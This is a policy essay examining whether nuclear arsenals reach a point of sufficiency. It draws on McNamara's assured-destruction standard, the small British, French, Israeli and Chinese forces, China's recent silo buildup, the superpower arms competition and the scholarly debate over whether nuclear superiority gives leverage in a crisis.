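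In his 1979 U.S. Senate testimony on the SALT II treaty, he took a very different view, arguing that the Soviet Union had backed down in crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba because American superiority had made the risks of going further look too great. He warned that by 1982 Soviet missiles would be accurate enough to destroy the Minuteman force. He thought such an attack unlikely but expected the shift to make Moscow more willing to take risks in regional conflicts. He also complained that assured destruction had turned strategy into "an engineering problem", in which the size of the opposing forces hardly mattered. Waltz later counted this as one of the main benefits of nuclear weapons.

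Kissinger's two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different problems. His question in Moscow is hard to answer if the problem is preventing a direct attack on the United States. In 1979 he was worried about allies and regions such as the Middle East, where American threats to use nuclear weapons first had offset the larger Soviet army. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an extract from his memoirs, Kissinger (1982) wrote that these threats became less and less credible once the Soviet Union had caught up. He did not think superiority was easy to recover, given the technology and cost, and wanted stronger conventional forces instead.

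His circumstances had changed as well. In 1974 he was defending his own negotiations, but by 1979 he was out of office and would support the treaty only if the government also spent more on defence. Arms Control Wonk credits his work on arms control but says he "changed his tune to fit the temper of the times". The crises he cited ended without nuclear war while the United States was ahead, but Soviet leaders might have been just as cautious if the two arsenals had been equal.

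### Objections to the threshold

In 1963 a White House critic called the Pentagon's reasoning arbitrary, in a comment on McNamara's missile plans published by the Office of the Historian. McNamara wanted 1,200 Minuteman missiles, and the critic thought the same arguments could justify 950. "How much 'assurance' of how much destruction is enough?" he asked. In expected conditions, the extra 250 missiles would raise Soviet deaths from 68 to 71 per cent of the population. He thought this increase was clearly not worth paying for. The extra missiles would make more difference if six assumptions about Soviet defences and the two sides' forces all turned out badly. Even if each bad outcome was as likely as the expected one, the chance of all six was 1 in 64. Insuring against this would cost about a billion dollars over five years.

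In that worst case, McNamara's 1,200 missiles would destroy 51 per cent of Soviet industry and his critic's 950 would destroy 45 per cent. The smaller force would therefore have been enough if the requirement had been 45 per cent instead of 50 per cent.

The critic had also noticed that McNamara kept changing his reasons for roughly the same number of missiles. McNamara justified his missile plans by counterforce in 1961, damage limitation in 1962 and assured destruction in 1963. The planned totals of land-based and submarine missiles in those years were 1,987, 2,163 and 1,972, although the list of Soviet targets had shrunk. A covering note to the comment suggests that these totals may have been the fewest the services would accept. This is good evidence that assured destruction did not determine the force's original size. It may have done more to limit later growth, since by 1967 the United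 States had 1,000 Minuteman launchers rather than the 1,200 planned earlier.

Another objection is that the United States did not plan to fight the war that the standard described. Only 215 of about 1,540 Soviet targets on the 1963 list were urban and industrial. Kissinger told the Senate that the government had shifted its targeting from civilian to military objectives in the early 1970s, but most of the targets on the 1963 list were already military. McNamara acknowledged the difference to Johnson in 1964, writing that if deterrence failed, firing everything at cities would be a poor use of the force because the United States would then want to limit the damage to itself.

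Assured destruction was a rule for buying weapons, and so was NSDM 16. In 1973 the *Summary Report of the Inter-Agency Working Group on NSSM 169* (Office of the Historian) noted that NSDM 16 was the only formal presidential guidance on nuclear policy, apart from directives for the arms talks, and that it dealt with acquisition. The report became the basis for new guidance in 1974 on how to use the weapons (National Institute for Public Policy, 2023). Rules for using weapons can undo a limit on buying them. The number of large Soviet cities changed slowly, but every new Soviet missile silo was a possible new target, and a military that had to cover them all could always justify asking for more warheads.

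Keith Payne, the president of the same institute, rejects the whole method in *How Much is Enough?* (Payne, 2010). He argues that McNamara's formula depends on a known link between the number of weapons and an opponent's thinking. Whether a threat works depends on what the opponent values, how much risk it will accept, how much it cares about the dispute and whether it believes the threat. These factors differ between opponents and can change during a crisis. Some leaders may care more about their bunkers than their cities. Others may doubt that an American president would kill millions of civilians over a regional conflict, in which case a smaller and more accurate weapon might deter them better. Payne concludes that "no number of nuclear weapons" can be linked predictably to successful deterrence. In his view, even knowing how many weapons would deter an opponent would not settle the size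 of the arsenal, because the weapons also have to limit damage if deterrence fails.

Payne is right that the table measures destruction, not how much a leader would fear it. But the same uncertainty weakens the case for larger forces, because nobody can show that 800 warheads would deter a particular leader better than 400. A leader who doubts that the president will retaliate at all has no obvious reason to fear a larger arsenal more. Payne mostly asks for more varied and adaptable weapons, which does not necessarily mean more of them.

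McNamara did not claim that his method was exact, and he told Johnson that "no mechanical rule" could replace judgement in deciding how far to insure against uncertainty. But the method could identify weapons that added very little. In the later estimates that Enthoven and Smith published, 200 warheads would kill 21 per cent of the Soviet population and destroy 72 per cent of its industry, and further increases brought sharply diminishing returns for their cost. A planner could therefore question a new bomber whose weapons would fall on small towns without knowing whether the true threshold was 200 warheads or 400. Payne himself does not object to using such target calculations to help guide purchases.

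Spending on strategic offensive forces fell while McNamara applied the standard, from $7.6 billion in the 1962 financial year to $5.1 billion in 1967, even though the total defence budget rose from $44.9 billion to $61.4 billion. The Joint Chiefs' staff suspected that the cost of the Vietnam War might have contributed more to the cuts than McNamara's philosophy did.

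## Small nuclear forces and China's buildup

Britain, France, Israel and China have always each had fewer nuclear warheads than the United States had Minuteman missiles in 1967. Strategists often describe such countries as practising minimum deterrence, which means keeping only the small force thought necessary to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. These four countries had less to spend than the superpowers, so they had more reason to ask how small a force would be enough. If any government found a sufficiency point and stopped there, it was probably one of these four.

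The idea also had supporters in Washington. *Reducing U.S. and Soviet nuclear arsenals* (Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel, 1985) traces it to the late 1950s, when the US Navy argued that 232 surviving Polaris submarine missiles could destroy all of Russia. Meanwhile, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, was adding 645 Soviet airfields to its list of targets. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Kennedy and Johnson, wrote in 1969 that for real political leaders "ten bombs on ten cities would be a disaster beyond history". If Bundy was right, McNamara's 400 warheads were many more than deterrence required.

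### Britain, France and Israel

For much of the Cold War, Britain judged its nuclear force by whether it could destroy Moscow. This "Moscow criterion" rested on the belief that Soviet leaders would not accept the loss of their capital and seat of government, whatever they might gain by attacking Britain. From 1968, Britain relied on four submarines with Polaris missiles to meet the criterion. But the Soviet Union was building interceptors around Moscow, and Britain could no longer be sure that its warheads would get through. It spent about £1 billion on Chevaline, a system that replaced one of the three warheads on each missile with decoys. Britain then met the same standard with fewer warheads, but at a much higher cost. It could also have chosen easier targets. David Owen, foreign secretary in the late 1970s, thought that much less damage than the criterion required would be enough to deter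 the Soviet Union.

Britain's numerical limit has been less firm. In 2010 the government planned to cut its stockpile from 225 warheads to no more than 180. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, their annual survey for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimate that the stockpile stayed at about 225. In 2021 the government raised the ceiling to 260 and stopped publishing details. Ben Wallace, then defence secretary, cited Russian work on missile defence as a reason for the increase. The same kind of threat had led to Chevaline.

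France based its standard on what an attacker could gain. In the 1960s strategists such as Pierre Gallois argued that a weaker country could deter a stronger one by threatening damage greater than the value of conquering it. Governments later called their policy "strict sufficiency", meaning the smallest arsenal that the strategic situation allowed. Each president could reassess that situation. After the Cold War, France scrapped its land-based missiles and cut its stockpile from more than 500 warheads to fewer than 300, a limit that Emmanuel Macron reaffirmed in 2020. In March 2026 he announced that France would add warheads to its stockpile, which Kristensen and Korda put at about 290, and would no longer disclose the total.

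Macron also offered to extend a French "nuclear umbrella" over Europe, according to The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world*. France did not obviously need to threaten more damage than before to deter an attack on itself, but it was offering to protect more countries. American planners had faced the same difficulty in protecting Western Europe during the Cold War.

Israel has never admitted to having nuclear weapons, so it has no public standard for judging whether its force is sufficient. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it has about 90 warheads, most of them for land-based missiles and aircraft, and think the number is probably stable. That apparent stability could partly reflect a lack of new evidence. Sufficiency is also easy for Israel to achieve, because none of its main regional enemies has nuclear weapons that could destroy its force in a first strike.

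### China's decades of restraint

China tested its first bomb in October 1964 and promised the same day never to use nuclear weapons first. A state that keeps such a promise has no use for a force designed to destroy an enemy's missiles before launch. It needs only enough weapons to retaliate, and Chinese leaders thought a small number would be enough. Mao Zedong told the Soviet ambassador in 1958 that four hydrogen bombs could completely destroy a country like West Germany, according to Chinese sources cited in *China's Nuclear Buildup* (Zhang 2026). Scholars often call China's standard "assured retaliation", as *China's Search for Assured Retaliation* does.

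For a long time, China could not count on being able to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Its early missiles were few and slow to prepare, and an attacker might have destroyed nearly all of them. Deterrence depended on the attacker being unsure whether it had found them all. According to a RAND study cited by the Carnegie Endowment (2016), this early strategy was "existential deterrence", and China later moved to "minimal" and then "credible minimal" deterrence. The changing labels suggest that China was still working towards a secure second strike long after it got the bomb.

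Zhang writes that in the 1980s China's leaders judged their nuclear force sufficient once it could strike back at Soviet cities, and that they then ended both the buildup and the production of material for bombs. Among the four countries, this is the best example of a government that reached a threshold and stopped there even though its rival had far more weapons, in this case tens of thousands of warheads. However, China was also cutting military spending at the time to develop its economy.

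The limit lasted longer than American intelligence expected. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 the agency projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s.

But China had built this force to deter the Soviet Union. It could do almost no damage to the United States, which was nearly an ally in the 1980s. Even in 2019, according to Zhang, most of China's roughly 290 warheads were on missiles that could not reach the continental United States.

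### Why a fixed threshold can require more weapons

James Forsyth, the dean of the US Air Force's staff college, argued in *Nuclear Weapons and Political Behavior* (2017) that the United States needed only several hundred warheads. He assumed that a surprise attack would destroy half of them, leaving enough to strike back more than 100 times. His main example of a small nuclear power content with its arsenal was China, which had about 260 warheads and seemed confident that they could restrain much larger powers. But Zhang dates the decision on the scale of China's new force to Xi Jinping's military reforms of 2015–16, so China had apparently decided before 2017 that its arsenal was too small. Forsyth could still be right about how many weapons deter, since Chinese leaders may be overestimating their needs.

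Much depends on his assumption that half the force would survive. A government that wants 50 warheads left after a first strike needs 100 if half survive, but 500 if its rival's technology cuts the survival rate to 10 per cent.

| Share surviving a first strike | Warheads needed for 50 survivors | Warheads needed for 50 to arrive if defences stop half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 200 |
| 25% | 200 | 400 |
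| 10% | 500 | 1,000 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2,000 |

A country that needs 50 surviving warheads must add 100 to its arsenal if the survival rate falls from 50 to 25 per cent, and 500 if it falls from 10 to 5 per cent. At low survival rates, it is usually better to make each weapon harder to destroy than to build more.

The calculation shows how a buildup can be consistent with a fixed threshold. China's arsenal has roughly doubled since 2019, which is the increase needed to offset a halving of the survival rate. But the calculation is easy to abuse, because a government can justify an arsenal of any size by assuming a low enough survival rate. A government's claim that it is only restoring its second strike is convincing if its old weapons had become easier to destroy and its new ones are harder to destroy.

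Feiveson and colleagues proposed to keep the requirement from rising. Under their plan for "finite deterrence", the United States and the Soviet Union would each have kept 2,000 warheads, about a tenth of what they had in 1985. Half would have been on bombers, and the rest on land-based and submarine missiles with one warhead each. The smaller force would have been harder to destroy, because the plan cut warheads much more than launchers. An attacker would have had fewer warheads for each target, and would have needed more than one warhead to destroy a single-warhead missile. Feiveson and colleagues calculated that about 1,000 warheads would survive a first strike, and thought that neither side could escape retaliation even by secretly doubling its force.

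The plan also required the two governments to ban weapons that could home in on bombers in flight, restrict missile tests, and strengthen the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Restrictions on anti-submarine technology would have helped too. 2,000 warheads would remain enough only if neither side became much better at destroying them. The United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002. The United States and Russia now each deploy slightly fewer than 2,000 warheads, according to Kristensen and Korda's figures, but both keep more than that in storage.

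### What China is building

The latest estimates of China's arsenal are similar. Kristensen and Korda put it at about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from 600 a year earlier. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research group, also estimated about 620 in July. The US Defense Department's report of December 2025 put the number in the low 600s.

China has never published a warhead total. The three estimates are not all independent, because Hans Kristensen and Matt Korda work on both the SIPRI and the FAS figures. Kristensen and colleagues can reproduce the Pentagon's figure from the forces they can observe only if they assign as many as 160 warheads to new missile silos.

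The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach 1,000 by the start of that year, China would need to add about 95 a year, but SIPRI estimates that it added 20 in 2025. The Pentagon has reported that production slowed. Since 2023, its annual reports have left out an earlier projection of about 1,500 warheads by 2035, which would still be less than half the current American stockpile.

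The most visible part of the expansion is three fields of silos in China's northern deserts, under construction since 2020. Yumen has 120 silos, Hami 110 and Yulin 90. The silos are about three kilometres apart and beyond the range of American conventional cruise missiles. The Pentagon says that China has probably loaded more than 100 of them. Kristensen and colleagues searched commercial satellite images and found no sign of widespread loading, though crews could have done it between satellite passes. China is also building more missile submarines and has given some of its bombers a nuclear role.

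Nearly all of China's warheads are probably still in storage, separate from their missiles. But China is developing radars and satellites that could let it launch its missiles before an incoming attack destroyed them. According to the Pentagon, the satellites can detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and get a warning to a command centre in three to four minutes. Launching on warning could save the missiles in silos without additional warheads, but leaders would have only minutes to decide whether the warning was real.

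### Explanations for the buildup

In Zhang's view, China has kept its old standard but now applies it to a different adversary. After 2011 its leaders came to see the United States as their main threat. They had few missiles that could reach it, and they worried that American precision weapons and missile defences could defeat them. Cunningham and Fravel (2015), in *Assuring Assured Retaliation*, warned before the silos appeared that such pressure might lead China to expand its force. Fravel, Hiim and Trøan (2023), in *The Dynamics of an Entangled Security Dilemma*, describe the problem as a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another less safe. They call it entangled because it involves both nuclear and conventional forces.

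The silos make sense as protection against a first strike. An attacker that didn't know which of the 320 were empty would have to target them all. Aiming two warheads at each would take 640, nearly half of those the United States has deployed on ballistic missiles. Feiveson and colleagues assumed in 1985 that two warheads per silo would destroy 80 per cent of the missiles. At that rate, 64 of China's silos would survive, though today's more accurate warheads would probably leave fewer.

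Zhao (2024), in *Political Drivers of China’s Changing Nuclear Policy*, doubts that survivability is the main reason for China's buildup. China did not build up significantly after Ronald Reagan announced a large missile defence programme in 1983, or after the United States left the missile defence treaty in 2002, and American defences have improved gradually since then. Zhang's history largely explains the lack of a buildup after 1983, when China was preparing to retaliate against the Soviet Union, but it explains less of the long delay after 2002. Zhao also argues that decoys or manoeuvrable missiles would counter missile defences more cheaply than hundreds of silos. This is a good argument if China was mainly worried about interceptors, but Zhao accepts that silos may help against a first strike.

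Another possible aim is freedom of action over Taiwan. The US government's 2022 review of nuclear policy warned that a larger arsenal could give China new options for coercion, including military provocations against American allies. A Chinese government confident of its second strike might expect Washington to stay out of a war over the island. Defense Priorities' *Raising the minimum* argues instead that China wants to avoid being coerced by the United States over Taiwan. The same silos would serve either purpose, but weapons for use in the region reveal more about China's aims because retaliation against American cities does not require them. The Pentagon thinks China is probably developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, and that its DF-26 missile, which can reach Guam, would suit them. It also believes China would probably consider using nuclear weapons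 first if defeat in Taiwan gravely threatened Communist Party rule, despite China's no-first-use pledge.

China's leaders have also valued nuclear weapons for status. Deng Xiaoping said in 1988 that China would not count as a major power without them and its satellites, and in 2016 Xi called them a "strategic pillar" of its great-power status. But a belief shared by every leader since Mao cannot by itself explain why the arsenal stayed small for decades and then doubled. Zhao also argues that Xi expects a larger force to change how Washington sees the balance of power and make it accept peaceful coexistence with China's political system. If so, no fixed number of surviving weapons would be enough, because the buildup would be meant to change American views. Brodie had similarly expected governments to seek political credit for the size of their stockpiles.

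Domestic politics may explain how China came to abandon its old limit. According to Zhao, Xi removed his predecessors' constraints on the military's nuclear plans, while the civilian experts who had defended a small arsenal lost influence. Senior Chinese specialists, including military ones, were still saying that the deterrent was largely credible shortly before foreign researchers found the silos. The buildup also seems to have been poorly supervised. American intelligence reported in 2024 that corruption had left some silos with malfunctioning lids. However, a closed group around Xi could have ordered the buildup for any of these reasons, so the experts' surprise is better evidence of who made the decision than of why.

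China's official response is also hard to interpret. State media dismissed the silos as windmills, and officials later denied any significant expansion. Zhao finds these denials strange if American weapons caused the buildup, since China could have openly blamed the United States. They are just as strange if China wanted prestige, because a secret arsenal cannot provide it. China did, however, display several new nuclear systems at a parade in September 2025.

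Several developments could help distinguish these explanations. If China mainly wants a secure second strike, it should invest in mobile launchers, submarines and early warning, and slow its buildup if the United States limits its defences and counterforce weapons. If China wants to match the American arsenal, an obvious shortcut is to put several warheads on each silo missile. It has had the technology to do this since the 1980s, but Kristensen and Korda do not think it has done so in the new silo fields. A large stock of low-yield regional weapons would suggest plans to threaten or fight a limited nuclear war.

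New plutonium production may be the earliest sign that China is building a much larger force. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that China's existing bomb material could support about 1,000 warheads, but that another 1,000 by 2035 would require new production. By some estimates, two reactors at Xiapu, on the south-east coast, could supply more than 330 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, although China says they are for civilian use. Zhang thinks bomb material constrains China less than many analysts assume. Even new production would not prove that China had abandoned its old standard, because Beijing promises to keep its forces at the "minimum level required for national security" and has never said what that level is.

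## Why the superpowers kept competing after mutual vulnerability

By the early 1970s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. If there is a point at which a state has enough weapons to retaliate, both had reached it and could have stopped building, but they kept competing for almost two more decades. This is the strongest evidence against the simple view that a state can have enough nuclear weapons but supposedly never enough AI.

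### What they built

The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, the year McNamara said that 400 could destroy over a third of the Soviet population. It then shrank as the armed forces retired short-range weapons, but the long-range forces grew. Between 1970 and 1980 the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled, to about 10,000, and the Soviet number roughly tripled, to about 7,000. By 1990 each side had more than 10,000. The whole Soviet stockpile grew from about 8,000 warheads in 1967 to about 40,000 in 1986, according to common estimates.

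Much of the growth came from multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile deliver warheads to several targets. The United States began deploying them in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the mid-1970s. MIRVs made striking first more attractive. Suppose two states each have 1,000 missiles in silos, and it takes two warheads to destroy a silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker could fire its whole force and destroy only half of its rival's. With three warheads per missile, it could destroy all 1,000 silos using 667 missiles and have 333 left.

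Missiles also became more accurate. In the Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and has about a 90 per cent chance today. If an attacker aimed two warheads at each of 200 silos, and each warhead succeeded or failed independently, the 1985 warheads would destroy about 34 silos and the modern ones about 198.

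Submarines were harder to attack than silos, but they were not always hidden. According to Lieber and Press, the United States trailed every deployed Soviet missile submarine during some periods of the Cold War. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), Austin Long and Brendan Green found that American intelligence also had important successes against mobile land-based missiles, and concluded that second-strike forces had been far more vulnerable than most analysts believed.

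### Fear of losing the second strike

Lieber and Press infer that a nuclear stalemate can be reversed. Better accuracy has made hardened silos less safe and better sensors have made weapons harder to hide, while arms reductions have left fewer weapons to spare.

In *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), Green examines whether American leaders had this worry at the time. He read some 20,000 pages of archival documents, mostly about 1969 to 1979. According to Mahnken's summary in *Book Review Roundtable*, most American decision-makers did not take the stalemate for granted. They worried whether their forces and communications would survive an attack, and whether Soviet leaders thought a nuclear war could be won. The Soviet Union was building deep shelters for thousands of party officials, and American intelligence analysts judged in a 1975 estimate that Moscow probably expected civil defence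 to help the country survive.

Green also found that Washington used arms control to compete. American officials feared that the Soviet command economy would win a race to build more weapons, so they sought limits on numbers. They left MIRVs and cruise missiles, where the United States led, largely unrestricted. *Roundtable XXIII-11* (Talmadge, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021) quotes a conversation in which Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told his British counterpart that one attraction of cruise missiles was that they made verification harder.

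Fear for one's own second strike is a good reason to buy quieter submarines or better communications, but a weaker reason to buy warheads accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos. MIRVs show how hard it can be to separate protecting retaliation from threatening silos. The Pentagon wanted them partly to preserve its ability to retaliate by overwhelming the interceptors that the Soviet Union was building. But the United States went on deploying MIRVs after a 1972 treaty strictly limited those interceptors, so by then it must have had other reasons to want them.

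It is also unclear how much less secure second-strike forces have become. In *New Era or New Error?* (2019), Ryan Snyder and Benoît Pelopidas object that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical basis for thinking that American missile submarines were becoming vulnerable. Lieber and Press themselves expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable forces, while weaker countries with small arsenals struggle. If so, new technology has increased the difficulty of maintaining a secure second strike much more for North Korea than for the United States.

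### Limiting the damage if deterrence failed

McNamara had limited spending on damage limitation because of its cost, but the number of Soviet weapons also made counterforce difficult. If an American attack had destroyed 95 per cent of 10,000 strategic warheads, 500 would have been left, more than McNamara's 400. Leaving only 50 would have required destroying 99.5 per cent. In *Sizing Post-Cold War Nuclear Forces*, a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Oelrich (2001) called counterforce "essentially hopeless" when Russia had thousands of weapons, but thought it might be less hopeless against a smaller arsenal.

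Robert Jervis and the political scientist Charles Glaser regard most of the competition as illogical. In their view, even if accurate missiles could have destroyed some Soviet weapons, no attainable attack could have reduced Soviet retaliation to a level that an American president would accept. Perkovich (2021), in *Nuclear Revolution Theory Survives Attack*, accuses Green of attacking a straw-man version of the theory. Jervis wrote *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) to criticise the competition, so the fact that it took place does not refute him, though it does refute anyone who expected governments to stop competing as soon as both could retaliate.

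In a debate published as *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019), Glaser also doubts that a smaller attack would have been much less bad. He argues that simple models count the people killed at once by the blast but leave out most deaths from fire and fallout, the effect of smoke on the climate, and what happens to a modern economy without electricity, ports or communications. Tens of explosions on major cities, and certainly hundreds, might make society collapse, after which further explosions would add little damage. But he acknowledges that he knows of no comprehensive public study of how damage rises with the size of an attack.

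If McNamara's estimates were roughly right, halving an attack from 800 warheads to 400 would have spared 26 million people in a country that would be ruined either way. Damage limitation can therefore have humanitarian value without making a war winnable. But preparing for it is dangerous, because preparations by either side give the other a reason to fire early.

The incentives are different when one side has few weapons. Lieber and Press argue that the small Soviet force of the 1950s made an American attack less likely in peacetime but would have drawn a massive strike if war had broken out, because the United States would have had a motive and an opportunity to destroy it.

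In *US Strategy and Force Posture for an Era of Nuclear Tripolarity* (2023), Lieber and Press suggested that the United States might avoid the costs of a new arms competition with Russia and China by rethinking its nuclear missions. One of their proposals was to reconsider the American prohibition on deliberately targeting civilians. This is a surprising proposal from two leading critics of the nuclear revolution, since it would move American planning closer to assured destruction. A force aimed at cities doesn't have to grow whenever China builds more silos. The moral objection is that the United States would openly plan to kill civilians.

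### Protecting allies

Oelrich describes how the American commitment to Western Europe affected the arms race from early on. While only the Americans had the bomb, they could make an invasion of Europe unattractive by threatening to destroy perhaps 100 to 200 Soviet cities. After the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, it would soon be able to threaten American cities in return. The United States responded in part by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, hoping to keep a relative advantage.

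Later competition may have had a similar purpose. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), Paul Avey's review of four recent books on the subject, reports Green's argument that competing hard in peacetime makes a protector's promises more credible and its alliances more cohesive. The historian Francis Gavin, whose book Avey also reviews, thinks few allies would have believed the American guarantee if Washington had accepted parity. Allies might then have built their own nuclear weapons.

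The case against superiority often leaves this problem aside. In *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, Preble and Ruiz (2026) argue that going beyond sufficiency gains a state nothing and provokes countermeasures. But they limit the argument to deterring a nuclear attack on a state's own territory, so it is easier to accept for a country that protects only itself than for one that also protects allies.

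Alliance commitments explain the American buildup better than the Soviet one. The Soviet Union had the larger army in Europe, so it did not need nuclear superiority to make up for weaker conventional forces. Even for the United States, it is uncertain how much the extra warheads reassured allies. West Germans could also take reassurance from the hundreds of thousands of American soldiers stationed in Europe, because a president would have found it hard to ignore their deaths in a Soviet attack.

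### Leverage in a crisis

Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist at Georgetown University, argues that superiority matters even when both sides can retaliate. A state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can run a greater risk of one, so its opponent is more likely to back down. His argument can be written as a simple inequality. Suppose a government would gain V by winning a dispute and lose C in a nuclear war. It does better to stand firm than to give way as long as the risk of war, r, is low enough:

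r < V / (V + C)

If a state would lose 99 times as much in a war as it would gain by winning a dispute, it can tolerate a risk of war of up to 1 per cent. If its rival would gain the same amount but lose 199 times that in a war, the rival can tolerate only 0.5 per cent and should give way first. But if the rival cares three times as much about the dispute, its limit rises to about 1.5 per cent, and the first state should give way instead.

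Glaser accepts this reasoning when the two sides face unequal costs, and says that deterrence theorists have long understood it. For example, the United States would bargain with North Korea from a stronger position if it could intercept most of North Korea's few missiles. But he disputes that the reasoning applies to two states with large survivable forces. Both would lose nearly everything in an all-out war, so C is effectively the same for each and only V can differ. The disagreement is then about whether leaders would see 100 million deaths as meaningfully better than 150 million, and Glaser doubts that historical evidence is enough to settle this.

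Kroenig compares a crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, and expects the driver of the smaller car to swerve first. Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College, writing in the same debate as Glaser, asks why the other driver would be more willing to die just because their car would be less damaged. She also examines one of Kroenig's cases, the 1999 conflict between India and Pakistan at Kargil in Kashmir. Pakistan started the conflict even though it probably had material for fewer bombs than India. India, the stronger side, barred its forces from crossing the line dividing Kashmir and did not open another front. In 1965, before either country had nuclear weapons, India had responded more aggressively to a similar incursion.

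Both camps care most about the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kissinger cited the withdrawal as a benefit of superiority. But President Kennedy also secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey, and Preble and Ruiz argue that the leaders responsible for nuclear decisions did not feel that superiority gave them leverage. Pegahi notes that only one of Kroenig's four quotations on Cuba comes from an American leader invoking an American nuclear advantage. American superiority may have made Khrushchev more cautious without making Kennedy bolder, which would partly support Kroenig.

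Green is more cautious than Kroenig about crises. In her contribution to Talmadge and colleagues, Fiona Cunningham points out that Green does not challenge the claim that nuclear advantages have no effect on how crises end. But he thinks that competing in peacetime can deter a rival from starting crises, make it waste resources and force it to make political concessions. Cunningham replies that all these benefits depend on the rival believing that a better arsenal would matter in a crisis or war. If that belief is false, the benefits last only as long as the rival holds it.

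### What the crisis statistics show

The main statistical support for the case for superiority came from Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He compared warhead totals in 52 pairings of nuclear states from 20 crises. The state with more warheads was more likely to achieve its aims, even after he controlled for conventional strength and for the way states select themselves into crises.

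Twenty crises is a small sample, and Glaser thinks many of them don't belong in it. He would exclude the Soviet-American disputes over the Congo in 1964 and Angola in 1975, among others, because the chance of nuclear war was too small to influence anyone's decisions. The more serious ones, such as Berlin and Cuba, came before mutual assured destruction was clearly established. This leaves no Soviet-American crisis that could show whether superiority helps once both sides have a secure second strike.

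In the same journal issue as Kroenig's study, Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined cases in which one state used a military threat to demand that another change its behaviour. They found that nuclear states were no more successful than others. In later work, quoted by the Carnegie Endowment, they called nuclear weapons "uniquely poor instruments of compellence" and found that superiority did not consistently help either. An older study by Paul Huth and Bruce Russett, also quoted there, covered crises from 1900 to 1980 and concluded that seeking nuclear superiority was unlikely to be the best way to protect allies. Sechser and Fuhrmann's study conflicts with Kroenig's less than it seems to, because a state can achieve its aims in a crisis by keeping what it already has, which would not count as a successful demand.

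Kroenig (2013) attacked their data on the blog Duck of Minerva. In 10 of 29 statistical models in their appendix, having nuclear weapons made a state's demands significantly less likely to succeed, which he considered too bizarre to believe. Readers suggested that weak states might make demands only when they were likely to succeed. Kroenig answered that the study's own tests ruled this out.

A more basic problem is how to measure superiority. Logan (2022), in *The Nuclear Balance Is What States Make of It*, argues that warhead counts leave out much of what a nuclear force can do. McGinnis-Welsh, in *Disentangling from Nuclear Superiority-Brinkmanship Theory*, says Logan's main example is 1966, when the United States had 11,232 strategic warheads but had loaded barely half of them on missiles and bombers. When Logan reran Kroenig's analysis with other measures, superiority no longer had a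 significant effect. He also found from archives and interviews that American and Soviet leaders judged the nuclear balance subjectively and inconsistently, so a scholar's count may not match what either side believed during a crisis.

The size of the gap between arsenals may matter too. Fanlo and Sukin (2023) find that superiority is associated with victory when two arsenals are of similar size but gives no advantage when they are very unequal. They suggest that a much weaker state usually concedes before a crisis begins, unless conceding would also threaten its existence, so the crises that do occur would involve weak states with nothing to lose by resisting. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because a list of crises leaves out those that concessions prevented. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examines who starts crises, and its results also count against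 the view that nuclear competition is worthwhile.

Mark Bell and Julia Macdonald, in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019), are not surprised that the results conflict. They think nuclear crises follow several different logics, so the answer depends on which cases researchers choose and how they code them. The statistics are too fragile to show that superiority is useless or to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it.

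### Golden Dome

All four motives appear in current American policy. In 2023 a bipartisan commission appointed by Congress called for a nuclear force that was larger, different in composition, or both, because the United States now had to deter Russia and China together. The purposes it gave for this force included reassuring allies and achieving American objectives if deterrence failed. Preble and Ruiz put the cost of modernising the American arsenal at $1.7 trillion and rising.

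The sharpest break with earlier policy is Golden Dome, a planned missile defence system that would include interceptors in space. Previous administrations designed their defences of American territory mainly against North Korea and relied on retaliation to deter Russia and China. President Trump's order of January 2025 called for defence against any foreign aerial attack, including one by a major power, and for a guaranteed American second strike. That May he put the cost at $175 billion and promised to finish the system before the end of his term. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the space-based interceptors alone could cost up to $542 billion over twenty years, even for a system meant to stop only a few missiles.

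Defending with interceptors in low orbit is expensive because they circle the earth, so only a small share are close enough to the launch site at any moment. An American Physical Society panel estimated in 2025 that stopping ten North Korean missiles fired together would take about 16,000 interceptors. Russia has hundreds of long-range missiles, so on this estimate Golden Dome is very unlikely to remove Russia's ability to retaliate.

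Even partial missile defences could make smaller forces less secure. Suppose 800 Russian warheads survived a first strike and were fired in return, and the defences stopped half of them. The remaining 400 would be enough by McNamara's standard. If only 60 Chinese warheads survived, the same defences would leave 30. Chinese planners would also have to estimate years in advance how well the defences might work, and they could hardly rely on them failing.

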